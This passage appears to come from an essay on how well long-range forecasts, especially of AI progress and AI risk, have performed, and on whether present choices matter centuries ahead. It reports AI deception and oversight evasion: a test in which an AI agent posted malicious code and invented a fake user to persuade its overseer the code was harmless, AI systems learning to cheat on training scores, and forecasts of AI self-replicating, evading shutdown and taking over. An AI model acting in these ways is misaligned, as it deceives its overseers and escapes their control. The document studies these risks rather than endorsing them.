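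This doesn't weaken the forecast that everyone will die, because the hunter-gatherers who never chose farming still left descendants. But people who worry about AI often say that humanity will lose control of its future, and Garfinkel thinks they should be more exact about what they mean. They might mean that individuals will have unusually little influence over their own lives, or that future people will be unusually dissatisfied with the world. Or they might mean that humanity will miss a rare chance to take control for the first time, by coordinating closely and making some of its choices permanent. He points out that any of these could happen even if AI systems did roughly what their users wanted. Missing the chance would be a loss only if the generation that had it would have chosen a better future than the one that came about by default.

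## How good have long-range forecasts been?

Yudkowsky and Soares think they can tell easy predictions from hard ones, and Hanson expects cultural change to speed up more than fiftyfold within a century or so. All three assume that people can foresee some things about the distant future. Past forecasts can test that assumption, but scoring a 25-year forecast means waiting 25 years.

### Bombs and borders

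In 1988 Philip Tetlock asked 13 people how likely various countries were to declare themselves nuclear powers within 5, 10 and 25 years. In 1997 he asked 34 people the same question, and also which countries would break up or have their borders redrawn. Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues (2024) scored the forecasts in *Long‐range subjective‐probability forecasts of slow‐motion variables in world politics*, after the last of them came due in 2022.

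The researchers wanted to test the view that small accidents change the course of history so quickly that nobody can forecast it more than a few years ahead. They aimed only to find some topic on which long-range forecasters did well, so they chose things that change slowly. They thought it far-fetched that anyone could name the American president 25 years ahead, but less so that someone could judge which countries would have nuclear weapons by then. They left out countries with almost no chance of getting nuclear weapons, such as Iceland, because including them would have made every forecaster look good.

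The table gives the average Brier scores, where zero is perfect and always answering 50% scores 0.25. The specialists were people who had worked or written on the topic, and the others were well-educated generalists.

| | 5 years | 10 years | 25 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Nuclear weapons:** specialists | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.05 |
| Others | 0.03 | 0.06 | 0.08 |
| Always answering "no change" | 0.02 | 0.10 | 0.12 |
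| **Borders:** specialists | 0.06 | 0.07 | 0.15 |
| Others | 0.06 | 0.07 | 0.15 |
| Always answering "no change" | 0.10 | 0.13 | 0.23 |

Specialists forecast the spread of nuclear weapons better than non-specialists did. Over 25 years, they gave an average chance of 72% to the declarations that happened and 9% to those that didn't, while non-specialists gave 52% and 13%. When specialists gave a declaration more than a 50% chance, they were wrong 23% of the time, compared with 45% for non-specialists, so they didn't do better by constantly raising alarms. One forecaster wrote in 1997 that India and Pakistan were about to declare and that North Korea was five to ten years away. India and Pakistan tested weapons the next year, and North Korea did so in 2006.

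Specialists were no better than non-specialists at forecasting border changes. They assigned a 37% probability to the changes that occurred within 25 years, while non-specialists assigned 41%. Errors also grew 2.5 times as fast with the forecast horizon for borders as for nuclear weapons.

Between the 5-year and the 25-year forecasts, the specialists' scores worsened by 0.03 on weapons and 0.09 on borders. This difference did not arise just because borders changed more often and were therefore harder to forecast. Someone who knew in advance what share of the listed countries would change, and gave that percentage for every country, would have seen their score worsen by 0.08 on either topic. Tetlock and colleagues suggest that the difference arises because building a bomb requires well-understood engineering, while political science has no such definite knowledge about secession. They also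 propose that accuracy generally falls faster where expertise gives no early advantage, but with only two topics, that is little more than a guess.

The study acknowledges other weaknesses. It had few participants, who spent about a minute on each country and could answer only in steps of 10%, so 65% of their answers were zero. The nuclear result is even less reliable because it depends on only three countries, and these were not all independent cases, since Pakistan tested its weapons in response to India. A forecaster who happened to worry about South Asia would therefore have seemed good at predicting nuclear proliferation in general.

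To see how much luck mattered, Tetlock and colleagues rescored the forecasts as if history had gone differently. The nuclear specialists' lead would have been slightly larger if Iran had acquired a bomb, but a nuclear war would have reversed it. In 1997 the specialists had put the chance of a nuclear war within ten years at 5%, against 13% for the others. They scored better because no war came, just as lower estimates of any catastrophe score better until it happens. If a war had broken out by 2007, the specialists would have scored 0.85 and the others 0.73, where lower scores are better.

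### Why there are so few studies like it

Before Tetlock's 25-year results were in, Luke Muehlhauser reviewed other forecasts made ten or more years ahead. He worked for Open Philanthropy, a grant-making foundation that wanted to know how far it could trust its own predictions. In *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?*, he concluded that it was hard to learn much from these forecasts. Most of the debate over long-range forecasting consisted of anecdotes about predictions that had come true or famous failures.

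Many old forecasts are too vague to score. One from 1964 was that by 2000 automation would have advanced to "sophisticated, high-IQ machines". Muehlhauser asks whether a machine would count if it only did well on IQ tests, or if it beat people at chess. The forecast was right if chess is enough, since the computer Deep Blue beat Kasparov in 1997, but badly wrong if the machine had to be generally intelligent. Another 1964 forecast was for a central store of data with "wide access" between 1971 and 1991. The decade in which the internet fulfilled it depends on whether "wide access" means thousands, millions or billions of users.

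Precise forecasts can be hard to check too. One forecast from 1980 was that 400 cities would have more than a million people by 2000. The researchers Muehlhauser commissioned to check such forecasts found population figures for other years but not for 2000, and sources define "city" differently.

The forecasters also seldom said how confident they were. Someone whose predictions come true half the time is well calibrated if they claimed to be 50% sure, but badly overconfident if they claimed 90%. Hardly any of the exercises included a simple baseline, such as a forecast that the existing trend would continue, so nobody can tell whether the questions were hard. As far as Muehlhauser could find, nobody involved in even the best-known studies later checked the results, which suggests that the forecasters had little reason to try to be accurate.

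Nobody knows enough about long-range forecasts to say whether their record is good or terrible. The evidence doesn't prove that they fail, but people who want governments to act on a 50-year forecast can't cite a good record to support it. Questions about what AI will be able to do in fifty years also easily become as vague as the one about high-IQ machines.

### Too soon, then too late

*Forecasting AI Progress* (2022) cites a count of about 1,300 public predictions of when human-level AI would arrive, and lists 19 surveys on the question, the first from 1972. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) calls the forecasting record "underwhelming". It cites Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala, who examined 95 predictions from before 2015 and found that the experts contradicted one another and that their predictions looked no different from those of non-experts.

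Armstrong and Sotala also found that many predictions said AI would arrive in 15 to 25 years. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) describes this as a persistent bias, in which experts say that AGI is about two decades away whenever they are asked. A date that keeps moving like this gives almost no information about when AGI will arrive, though it will eventually be right if AGI ever does. Early researchers were too optimistic largely because they underestimated how hard it is to give a machine perception and common sense. In the same period, I. J. Good expected an ultraintelligent machine before 2000.

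In surveys after 2016, the forecast dates moved later, and most group estimates fell between 2040 and 2070. Then, between a survey in 2022 and another in 2023, the median moved 13 years earlier, to 2047, a large revision for a single year. But 2047 was still only 24 years away, so the new date also fits the old habit of forecasting AI a few decades ahead.

Douglas Hofstadter, a cognitive scientist whose book *Gödel, Escher, Bach* (1979) drew many people into AI, made the opposite mistake from the early optimists. When he began to think about minds and machines around 1960, one typing error could ruin a program, and he expected it to take hundreds of years to produce anything even remotely like a human mind. Then computers beat the best players at chess and Go, translated between languages and wrote poetry. In *Doug Hofstadter*, an interview from the time of GPT-4, Kim asked him about his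 fears, and he said it was traumatic to watch his core beliefs collapse. Part of him now thought that machines would eclipse humanity in five years, part of him said twenty, and part of him had no idea.

He misjudged what thinking requires as well as the speed of progress. He told Kim that he would never have expected deep thought from a network whose signals travel in only one direction, as they do in large language models. His expertise did not prevent this mistake and may even have made him more confident.

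Hofstadter had always accepted that machines could rival people in principle, but he wasn't worried, because that seemed so far off. Some of the professor's opponents in *Erewhon* said the same. Hofstadter's case shows how quickly that comfort can disappear. Still, it is one man's story, chosen because it is striking, so Muehlhauser's complaint about anecdotes applies to it.

### The tournament's first results

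The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament of 2022 avoids most of the problems Muehlhauser identified. Its participants answered precise questions with probabilities and competed for accuracy. By mid-2025 the organisers could score 38 of its 172 questions. Four of those were about AI progress, and the Forecasting Research Institute reports the probabilities participants had given to the results that AI systems later achieved.

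| Result | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH (competition problems) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

Better language models were behind all four results, so the results were not independent, and the low forecasts were closer to one big mistake than to four. If the results had been independent, the superforecasters' figures would have implied a chance of about 1 in 32,000 that all four would happen, and the experts' figures about 1 in 500.

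The participants underestimated progress in AI but overestimated it in two climate technologies. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, while the superforecasters' median forecast was $4.50 and the experts' was $3.50. For the amount of carbon dioxide that machines would remove from the air, the superforecasters' median was 32 times the true figure and the experts' was 60 times. The experts were therefore more accurate than the superforecasters on AI but less accurate on both climate questions. Perhaps experts expect quick progress in whatever they study, and did better on AI because progress there was quick.

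Over all 38 questions, superforecasters and experts did about equally well, and both did far better than educated members of the public. But individual participants failed to beat a rule that extended the current trend, or even one that assumed nothing would change. Taking the median of all the forecasts greatly improved accuracy, but it still did not beat extending the trend. The Forecasting Research Institute explains that many of the questions were about slow-moving quantities or unlikely events, which suit such rules. Tetlock's questions about nuclear weapons and borders were of the same sort, but over 25 years his forecasters did beat the rule that assumed no change.

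These scores still don't show whose long-run forecasts to trust, since accuracy had almost no correlation with beliefs about the risks by 2100. But three years and 38 questions may not be enough to reveal a connection, and more questions resolve in 2030. One of them avoids the vagueness of "AGI" by relying on a named judge. It asks whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that AGI exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and experts 9%.

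People who forecast AI only a year ahead have done better. In *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?*, the research organisation Epoch AI compares the median forecasts from a survey with the best scores AI systems achieved on five tests. The forecasters expected 40% on FrontierMath, a set of extremely hard mathematics problems, and the best score was 40.7%. They were also nearly exact on a test of open-ended machine-learning problems. They overestimated the score on a test of fixing software (88% forecast, 80.9% actual) and underestimated it on a test of using computers (60% forecast, 72.6% actual). Their largest error was on a cybersecurity test, where they expected 62% and the best system scored 82%.

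Grey and Segerie claim that capabilities often emerge sooner than experts expect. This was true in the tournament, but in the one-year survey the errors were smaller and ran in both directions, so a planner who moved every date earlier would sometimes have overcorrected.

### Extending the trend

If trends beat judgement, an obvious way to forecast AI is to find a trend and extend it. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) gave a reason for optimism about this approach. Although nobody can predict individual breakthroughs, progress in fields such as computer hardware, genomics and solar energy has been remarkably regular over longer periods.

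The most influential trend in AI comes from METR, a non-profit organisation that tests AI systems. METR measures a system's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the system completes 50% of the time. (This measures capability and is unrelated to the forecast horizon.) Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that time horizons on METR's tasks, which are largely about software, double about every 3.6 months. The best public models now have time horizons of up to 27 hours on METR's newer, harder tasks.

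The doubling time is much more certain than the time horizons themselves. METR treats how long people take on each task as exactly known, even where few people attempted the task or nobody finished it. *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) allowed for those uncertainties and found that the doubling time never changed by more than 10%. However, a plausible error in the human times could make the time horizons 2.3 times too long or too short.

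It is less clear that each doubling of the time horizon represents the same amount of progress. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that tasks that take people 30 minutes are hardly more difficult for AI than those that take 2 minutes, but that difficulty rises steadily beyond 30 minutes. Extending the time horizon from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than extending it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

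The larger problem for long-range forecasters is that the trend keeps getting steeper. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) gave a doubling time of about 196 days for the whole period it covered and about 131 days for the years since 2023. By November the figure was 3.6 months, or about 110 days. Over six months, the choice of rate matters only moderately, because time horizons would grow 1.9-fold at the slowest of these rates and 3.2-fold at the fastest. But over ten years, a time horizon that starts at 27 hours would reach about 5,000 years of full-time work for one person at the slowest rate and nearly 150 million years at the fastest.

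People also disagree about how widely the trend applies. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* found an acceleration on three measures, mostly in programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answers and developers can easily train systems to improve. Models have done poorly on some tasks that call for judgement. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff judged none of the results useful. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

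In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the writer Ramez Naam (2026) makes a related complaint, comparing extrapolations with what OpenAI and Google report about their own use of AI. For tasks that the systems complete 80% of the time, he finds that the extrapolated task lengths are 33 times those in OpenAI's data and 41 times those in Google's. Some of the figures he criticizes are estimates that other people derived from a different index of AI ability, so his results are weaker evidence against METR's own measurements. They do show that a perfectly regular trend on tests can still mislead someone who wants to know what AI will do in an office.

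### Fifty years and more

Nobody has scored a large set of probabilistic forecasts that reach fifty years ahead. Tetlock and colleagues tried to estimate accuracy at that range by fitting a curve to their scores at 5, 10 and 25 years and extending it. On the extended curve, soon after fifty years, forecasts about borders become no better than answering 50% to every question, while the nuclear specialists' forecasts are still better than that after a hundred years.

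The second result is less impressive than it sounds. Someone who answered "no change" to every question about nuclear weapons scored 0.12 at 25 years, far better than the 0.25 for always answering 50%. A forecaster could therefore beat 0.25 for a century merely because most countries never build a bomb. The curve also depends on the assumption that the world will keep changing much as it did between 1988 and 2022.

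Tetlock's participants did make some forecasts that reach to 2097, about whether anyone will use a nuclear weapon in combat. These forecasts show what it takes to stretch a short-range estimate over a century. Suppose an event has a constant hazard rate *h*, meaning that its chance of happening in any given year, if it has not happened before, is always *h*. The chance that it happens within *T* years is then

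1 − (1 − *h*)^*T*.

An event with a 1% chance of happening each year has a 63.4% chance of happening at least once in a century. Most people raise their estimates too little as the period gets longer. The nuclear specialists avoided this mistake. Their average of 5% for ten years compounds to 40% over a hundred, which matches the estimate they gave. The others' 13% for ten years compounds to 75%, but they gave 42%.

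Consistent forecasts can still be inaccurate, and the calculation depends on the hazard rate staying constant. That is a strong assumption for nuclear war, and it is untenable for AI because the danger in any year would depend on what that year's systems could do. Expertise is also harder to rely on for AI. Nuclear specialists knew what a country needed to build a bomb, and those requirements did not change, but Hofstadter's experience suggests that even the people who have thought hardest about intelligence don't know what a machine needs to be intelligent.

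So the record gives fair support to the premise that nobody can say what AI systems will be able to do several decades from now. It doesn't show whether the next forecasts will be too high or too low. Forecasters expected too much of AI in the 1960s and too little in 2022, and with so few cases, the latest error is weak evidence about the direction of the next one.

Most of these were also mistakes about dates, which are weak evidence against a forecast that something will happen eventually. If machines that rival people appear this century, Good and Hofstadter will both have been wrong by decades or more, but a historian in the year 3000 might reasonably say that both were right about the main point, that such machines would appear.

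The sceptics' position has a similar gap. Tetlock could score forecasts only up to 25 years ahead, so to conclude that forecasts must be worthless at 1,000 years if they are poor at 25 is to extrapolate to forty times that horizon. The conclusion may well be true of most topics, but Tetlock found that accuracy already fell much faster for one topic than for another in the same survey.

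## What forecasters say about the next thousand years

Forecasts for the year 3000 can show what people disagree about, even though nobody can check them in time to learn from them. The Forecasting Research Institute collected some in 2023, during a study of why thoughtful people differ so much about AI. In its tournament the year before, experts and superforecasters had argued for months without their views converging. Some readers suspected that the superforecasters had not fully absorbed the case for worry, so the Institute assembled a smaller group to focus only on AI. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, reported the results in March 2024, and the journal *Risk Analysis* published them in 2025 as *Belief updating in AI-risk debates*.

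### Eight weeks of argument

The 11 sceptics were nine superforecasters and two experts, all of whom had put the chance of extinction by AI before 2100 below 1%. The 11 worried participants were AI safety researchers and generalists who knew AI well, and the organisers expected each of them to put that chance above 10%. In April and May 2023 the two groups debated on an online forum. Every two weeks, each participant also had a video call with someone from the other side, in which they tried to summarise each other's views. The median sceptic put in 80 hours and the median worried participant 31.

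The main question was whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. This meant either human extinction or a collapse, beginning before 2100, that kept annual world output below $1 trillion or the population below one million for at least a million years. The definition is so demanding that even a disaster killing 99.9% of humanity would not count if the roughly eight million survivors slowly rebuilt.

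The worried group's median fell from 25% to 20%, and the sceptics' rose from 0.10% to 0.12%. The debate caused little of even this small convergence. Six worried participants lowered their estimates, three of them because governments and the public had begun to take AI more seriously. One sceptic saw about a 50% chance that events in the next seven years would change the forecast, almost certainly upwards, and so raised it tenfold at once. This was sound reasoning, because people who expect to raise an estimate later should already hold a higher one. The same sceptic then raised it tenfold again, "with frankly very little in the way of logic".

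The participants also looked for questions that would be settled before 2030 and would bring their views closer together. The best they found was whether METR or a similar organisation would conclude that AI systems could copy themselves, acquire resources and avoid being shut down outside the laboratory. The worried group's median probability for this was 25%, and the sceptics' was 1%. Rosenberg and colleagues calculated that learning the answer would remove only about 5% of the disagreement between a typical pair. Participants also disagreed about what some events would mean. If the world economy grew by more than 15% in a single year before 2070, ten of them would worry more, because it would show that AI was very powerful, and eight would worry less, mostly because it would show that people could control it.

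### What the 40% and the 30% measure

One participant suggested a survey about a wider range of outcomes, some of them over the next thousand years. The survey covered six very bad outcomes, each listed below with each group's median probability that it would happen by 2100. Participants assumed that nothing other than AI would wipe out humanity first.

| Outcome by 2100 | Worried | Sceptics |
|---|---|---|
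| People deliberately use AI to cause extinction | 0.5% | 0.03% |
| AI causes extinction intentionally | 12% | 0.02% |
| AI causes extinction by accident or as a side effect | 3% | 0.01% |
| AI, or people using it, cut the population to less than half its 2023 level | 5% | 1% |
| Well-being falls below 4 out of 10, mainly because people misuse AI | 2% | 4% |
| Well-being falls below 4 out of 10, mainly because of AI itself | 1% | 2.5% |
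| **Any of the six (a separate question)** | **35%** | **7.6%** |

Well-being here means how people in the median country rate their own lives. That country was Bolivia in 2020–2022, with a score of about 5.7.

The worried group gave a median probability of 60% that none of the six outcomes would happen in the next thousand years, and the sceptics gave 70%, which leaves 40% and 30% for at least one of them. The careers advice organisation 80,000 Hours concluded in *Why experts and forecasters disagree about AI risk* (2024) that even some sceptics see a real chance of catastrophe within a thousand years. This is true if "catastrophe" includes a world full of miserable people. Up to 2100, at least, misery accounts for most of the probability the sceptics give to the six outcomes, while extinction accounts for most of the worried group's. The survey had no question on how likely extinction alone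 was over a thousand years, so the two groups may still disagree widely about that.

The 40% and 30% estimates cover a broader set of outcomes than the 20% and 0.12% estimates, as well as a longer period. The worried group's estimate for existential catastrophe by 2100 is about 170 times the sceptics'. Its estimate for the six outcomes by the same date is less than five times as high, and its estimate for those six outcomes over a thousand years is 1.3 times as high. Measured as a ratio, the gap between the groups narrowed more from broadening the outcomes than from lengthening the period. In percentage points, though, broadening the outcomes widened the gap from 20 to 27, and lengthening the period then narrowed it to 10.

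### How a long horizon brings people together

Forecasts of total risk can converge over a long horizon even when nobody has learned anything new. If the hazard rate *h* is constant, the probability of disaster within *T* years is P = 1 − (1 − *h*)^*T*. Suppose one person thinks the hazard rate is 0.1% a year and another thinks it is 1%. Over 50 years, the first expects a 5% risk and the second a 39% risk. Over 10,000 years, both regard disaster as practically certain. They still disagree tenfold about the danger in any given year, but their totals converge because both approach the 100% limit.

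A danger of one in a thousand this year can add up to near-certainty over 10,000 years, but only if the danger persists. The table shows what happens to a hazard rate that starts at 0.1% a year if it stays constant, shrinks slowly (to half its original level in the second century, a third in the third, and so on), or halves every century.

| Period | Constant | Shrinks slowly | Halves every century |
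|---|---|---|---|
| 50 years | 5% | 5% | 5% |
| 100 years | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| 1,000 years | 63% | 25% | 18% |
| 10,000 years | Almost 100% | 40% | 18% |

If the rate halves every century, the yearly risks add up to about 10% in the first century, 5% in the second, 2.5% in the third and so on, for a sum of about 20%. The actual chance of disaster levels off slightly lower, at about 18%, because disaster can strike in a later century only if it has not already struck. If the rate shrinks slowly, the total eventually approaches 100%, though it takes far longer than 10,000 years to get close. The long-run risk therefore depends on how fast people learn to manage AI, not only on whether they do. All three columns are identical for the first hundred years, so a century of experience might not show which one we were in.

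The study's forecasts also imply hazard rates, but only rough ones, because calculating them requires treating each group's medians as if they were one person's beliefs.

| Period | Worried: chance of any of the six | Implied yearly rate | Sceptics: chance of any of the six | Implied yearly rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before 2100 | 35% | 0.56% | 7.6% | 0.10% |
| 2100–2200 | 3% | 0.05% | 12% | 0.14% |
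| 2200–3023 | 1% | 0.002% | 20% | 0.035% |

Neither group expects the danger to stay constant. If the sceptics' rate before 2100 lasted for a thousand years, their total would be about 64%, more than twice what they gave. The worried group's rate falls nearly 300-fold, so its members seem to think that people who reach 2200 in good shape will have little left to fear from AI. The groups' totals are similar because the worried group's barely grows after 2100 while the sceptics' keeps rising, not because both are approaching 100%. Adding up the three periods even gives the sceptics a slightly higher total, at just under 40% against 39%. That doesn't match the sceptics' answer of 70% for none of the six, but the medians of separate questions need not be consistent, since each may come from a different person.

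### 2045 or 2450

Another question also showed the groups' different views about timing. The researchers asked participants in what year, if ever, they would agree that AI had displaced humans as the main force determining the future, with at least as much power over humans as humans had over other species in 2023. The worried group's median answer was 2045 and the sceptics' was 2450. Three sceptics answered "never".

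The sceptics arrived at 2450 even though they expected AI to surpass human cognitive performance in more than 95% of economically relevant fields by 2100. Their median probability for this was 90%, slightly above the worried group's 88%. They thought that the last few per cent might include important tasks that still required people, as happened with self-driving cars, and that robots would lag behind software. They also gave a 20% chance that people would build such AI by 2100 but not use it widely, compared with 4% in the worried group. These are reasons to expect a delay, but it is less clear why it should last three and a half centuries, and Rosenberg and colleagues say this needs more research.

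The question is also ambiguous. In a comment on the Institute's summary, *Results from an Adversarial Collaboration on AI Risk (FRI)* (2024), the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt asked whether AI would count as having displaced humans if people followed the advice of AI systems that served their interests, or if they slowly turned themselves into AIs. Some participants did not regard displacement as bad, so each group's dates are forecasts of when AI will become dominant, not of when a disaster will happen.

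### Eleven people on each side

In a group of 11, the median is the sixth answer in order. If three more sceptics had answered "never", their median would have been "never" instead of 2450. The organisers also chose participants because they disagreed, so neither group's median represents the opinion of experts or superforecasters in general. That selection partly explains the size of the gap between the medians.

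Open Philanthropy paid for the study and also funds work on reducing the risks of AI, so it has an interest in how seriously people take them. Its staff recommended some of the worried participants and some of the reading for the sceptics. Under the rules, a panel of its researchers would also decide whether AI had caused a catastrophe. Open Philanthropy's involvement probably had little effect on the sceptics' 30%, because the organisers had picked the sceptics for their low estimates in the earlier tournament. It matters more for the worried group, which might have given different numbers if someone else had recommended participants.

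More seriously, the participants themselves had little faith in their numbers. One sceptic called such long-term forecasts very unreliable, and a worried participant described their own as a back-of-the-envelope calculation. The answers could also change with more thought. The worried group considered what it would mean if AI killed large and growing numbers of people in two separate events by 2030. After about ten minutes, most treated this as one of the worst possible signs. After about an hour, their median estimate of existential catastrophe in that case was 17%, lower than their estimate without it. Individual answers ranged from 6% to 90%. Rosenberg and colleagues accept that there is no evidence anyone can forecast technological change well over such long periods.

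The 40% and 30% figures are weak evidence of how dangerous the next thousand years will be, but they are better evidence that someone can reject nearly every warning about this century and still not expect AI to be safe in the long run.

### Trouble within three years

Some people now expect trouble much sooner than even the worried group did. One is Paul Christiano, who developed the technique of training AI models on people's ratings of their answers. In Toronto in November 2026, he warned of "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next three years" (Field, 2026, *'Sock puppets'*, Forbes Australia). He also saw meaningful risks in the next six to twelve months. According to *Driverless* (Wells, 2026), he meant by a takeover that AI systems pursuing their own goals would run things as humans do today, and that even the American president would be as powerless to stop them as an ordinary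 person is to stop the US military. He thought it reasonably likely that many people would die.

The week after joining the board of the OpenAI Foundation, Paul Christiano said on a podcast, speaking as a private citizen, that the risk of an AI takeover in the next year was nearer to 10% than to 1% (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%*). In an interview with Patel (2026, *Paul Christiano*), he also put the chance of a superintelligence able to overthrow the government within a year at one in three if nothing slowed progress. *Christiano Puts Three-Year AI Takeover Odds Near 50% if Labs Fail* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports his three-year estimate as close to 50% if AI companies take no proactive steps.

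The yearly risk seems to rise in these estimates. A constant 10% a year would come to 27% over three years, and reaching 50% would take about 25% in each of the second and third years. The one-year and three-year figures are only loosely comparable, since only the three-year figure clearly assumes that the companies do nothing. Christiano's 50% and the worried group's 20% are not directly comparable either, because a takeover is closer to the study's question about AI displacing humans than to its definition of existential catastrophe.

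If he is right, a 10% risk next year is reason enough to act, and the argument from the distant future is hardly needed. Like Yudkowsky and Soares, he claims to know what is going wrong, so he isn't arguing from ignorance. He says that training rewards AI systems for getting high scores rather than for helping people, and that they are already learning to cheat. In one test he described, an AI agent posted malicious code online, then invented a fake user to persuade the person in charge that it was harmless.

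He may be wrong about the timing, and people will soon be able to check, unlike with a forecast for the year 3023. But if AI companies do nothing and no takeover happens by late 2029, that will be only moderate evidence against his 50% estimate, because three years without a takeover are twice as likely if the danger is negligible as if it is 50%.

The long-run argument matters mainly to people who are not persuaded by such warnings, and the sceptics of 2023 were hard to persuade. The researchers had asked them how their estimates of the risk of existential catastrophe would change if, by 2030, at least three of five named AI safety researchers, including Christiano, halved their own. Seven of the nine sceptics who answered said their estimates would not change. The question tested their response to reassuring news, but they would probably have treated a warning from Christiano in much the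 same way.

Some sceptics still saw reason for concern within this century. The median sceptic gave a 1% chance that AI would kill more than 60% of humanity within a five-year period before 2100, compared with 32% for the median worried participant. One sceptic wrote that governments should respond to a 1% chance of such a disaster the same way as to a 25% chance, because both are far too high. For anyone who finds 1% tolerable, the remaining reason for concern is the sceptics' higher estimates for later centuries, but a 20% chance of trouble after 2200 is a reason to act today only if action today can reduce it.

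## Do present choices still matter in the distant future?

Philosophers raise two standard doubts about whether anything people do today can reduce a danger centuries away. The first, called washing out, is that an action's effects might fade long before the danger arrives. The second, called cluelessness, is that the effects might last, but nobody could reasonably judge whether they were good or bad overall.

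### How an effect washes out

Suppose a government passes a law today that would prevent an AI disaster in the year 3000, as long as the law stays in force. A later government might repeal it. Or every country might have adopted the same rule by 2100 anyway, in which case passing it early made no difference in the long run. The philosopher Christian Tarsney, in *The Epistemic Challenge to Longtermism*, builds a model around both kinds of event. If such cancelling events come at an average rate of *r* a year, the chance that none has happened after *t* years, so that the action still matters, is

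e^(−*rt*).

| Cancelling rate | After 50 years | After 1,000 years | After 10,000 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% a year | 61% | 0.005% | Practically zero |
| 0.1% a year | 95% | 37% | 0.005% |
| 0.01% a year | 99.5% | 90% | 37% |

Tarsney counts from a thousand years in the future, but his formula works from any date, and these figures count from today. The same arithmetic that makes a small yearly danger nearly certain to occur over a long enough period also applies to precautions. If today's precautions have a small chance of being repealed each year, they are nearly certain to lapse eventually.

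Nobody knows the cancelling rate, and this uncertainty makes present choices more likely to matter in the distant future than one might expect. Suppose the rate is equally likely to be 1% or 0.01% per year. The chance that an action still matters after 1,000 years is then the average of 0.005% and 90%, or about 45%. Averaging the two rates first would give only 0.6%. As Tarsney explains, the longer we go without a cancelling event, the more reason we have to think the rate is low.

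A law against dangerous AI might lapse after thirty years, but if it prevented human extinction in that time, its effect would last as long as humanity did. The law itself needs to last a long time only if the danger is far off, so washing out is a much more serious problem for people who worry about the year 3000 than for people who worry about 2050.

### A million dollars

Tarsney uses the model to test longtermism, the view that what we ought to do depends mainly on how our actions might affect the very distant future. He compares two ways of spending $1 million. Health programmes in poor countries would provide about 10,000 years of healthy life. Research on preventing existential catastrophes would very slightly raise the chance that an intelligent civilisation exists a thousand years from now.

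To estimate how slightly, he supposes that humanity could raise its chance of surviving the next thousand years by one percentage point if it worked on nothing else. A million dollars buys about 20,000 of the 10¹⁶ hours that people will work in that time, so its share of the improvement is 2 × 10⁻¹⁴. He also assumes that people stay on Earth and enjoy six billion years of healthy life each year. The research then gains, on average, 0.00012 years of healthy life for every year that the difference lasts. Since the difference lasts about 1/*r* years, the research does more good than the health programmes only if

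0.00012 ÷ *r* > 10,000, or *r* < 0.000000012.

The threshold allows about one event every 83 million years that cancels the effects of present choices. Tarsney thinks this is extremely demanding, since a new intelligent species might well evolve on Earth sooner than that and take our place.

However, he deliberately chose figures unfavourable to longtermism. If the million dollars reduced the risk 5,000 times as much, and each year of the future were a hundred times as valuable, the research would be the better choice at any cancelling rate below about 0.6% a year. Settling other stars would also strengthen the case for the research, because the number of stars within reach grows roughly with the cube of time. In that case, even with the original estimate of what a million dollars can do, the threshold would be 0.0135% a year, or one cancelling event every 7,400 years.

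Tarsney thinks it is a mistake to pick one set of figures. He proposes giving at least a one-in-a-thousand chance to settling space and, if that happens, at least a one-in-a-thousand chance to a cancelling rate of one per million years or lower. Even at the minimum combined chance of one in a million, these possibilities make the research at least 47 times as good as the health programmes.

He concludes that longtermism survives the objection if we are willing to multiply any payoff, however huge, by its probability, however small. But on some plausible views of the world, it survives only because of tiny chances of enormous payoffs, which makes him uneasy. Narayanan and Kapoor had the same worry when they compared such calculations to Pascal's wager. He also suspects that we should care about the next thousands or millions of years rather than billions, and that preventing extinction is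 more promising than reforming institutions or values, because later generations can more easily undo a reform or achieve it without our help.

### Not knowing whether the effects are good

James Lenman, in *Consequentialism and Cluelessness* (2000), imagines a bandit in what is now southern Germany who, around 100 BC, spares a pregnant woman on a whim. She turns out to be a distant ancestor of Adolf Hitler. MIT OpenCourseWare's *Notes on Lenman, “Consequentialism and Cluelessness”* (2009) sets out his argument. Many of our most important actions, and a great many trivial ones, affect which people will exist. Those people's actions affect who exists after them, and the effects continue through later generations. The effects that anyone can foresee are therefore a tiny fraction of the total. Lenman meant this as an objection to consequentialism, the theory that the right action is the one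 with the best consequences, but it is a problem for anyone who cares about consequences at all.

Hilary Greaves argues in *Cluelessness* (2016) that an action's effects don't die away over time, contrary to what some philosophers have thought. Someone who stops to help an old woman across the road delays other people by a few seconds, and so changes which children some of them conceive. The good and bad effects are also unlikely to cancel exactly. If an action has *n* independent effects, each equally likely to do one unit of good or one unit of harm, the typical size of the total grows with √*n*, from about 8 units for 100 effects to about 80 units for 10,000. This is compatible with Tarsney's model, in which only the difference that the action was meant to make washes out, while its accidental effects may go on growing.

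Greaves thinks we can ignore accidental effects of this kind when we decide what to do. For every story in which helping the old woman leads to a murderous dictator in the 22nd century, there is an equally plausible story in which not helping her does. If we give both the same probability, they make no difference to the expected value of helping. Lenman objects that this relies on the principle of indifference. But Greaves needs only a restricted version of the principle, which doesn't require us to decide how to divide the future into possibilities, because each story is already paired with its opposite.

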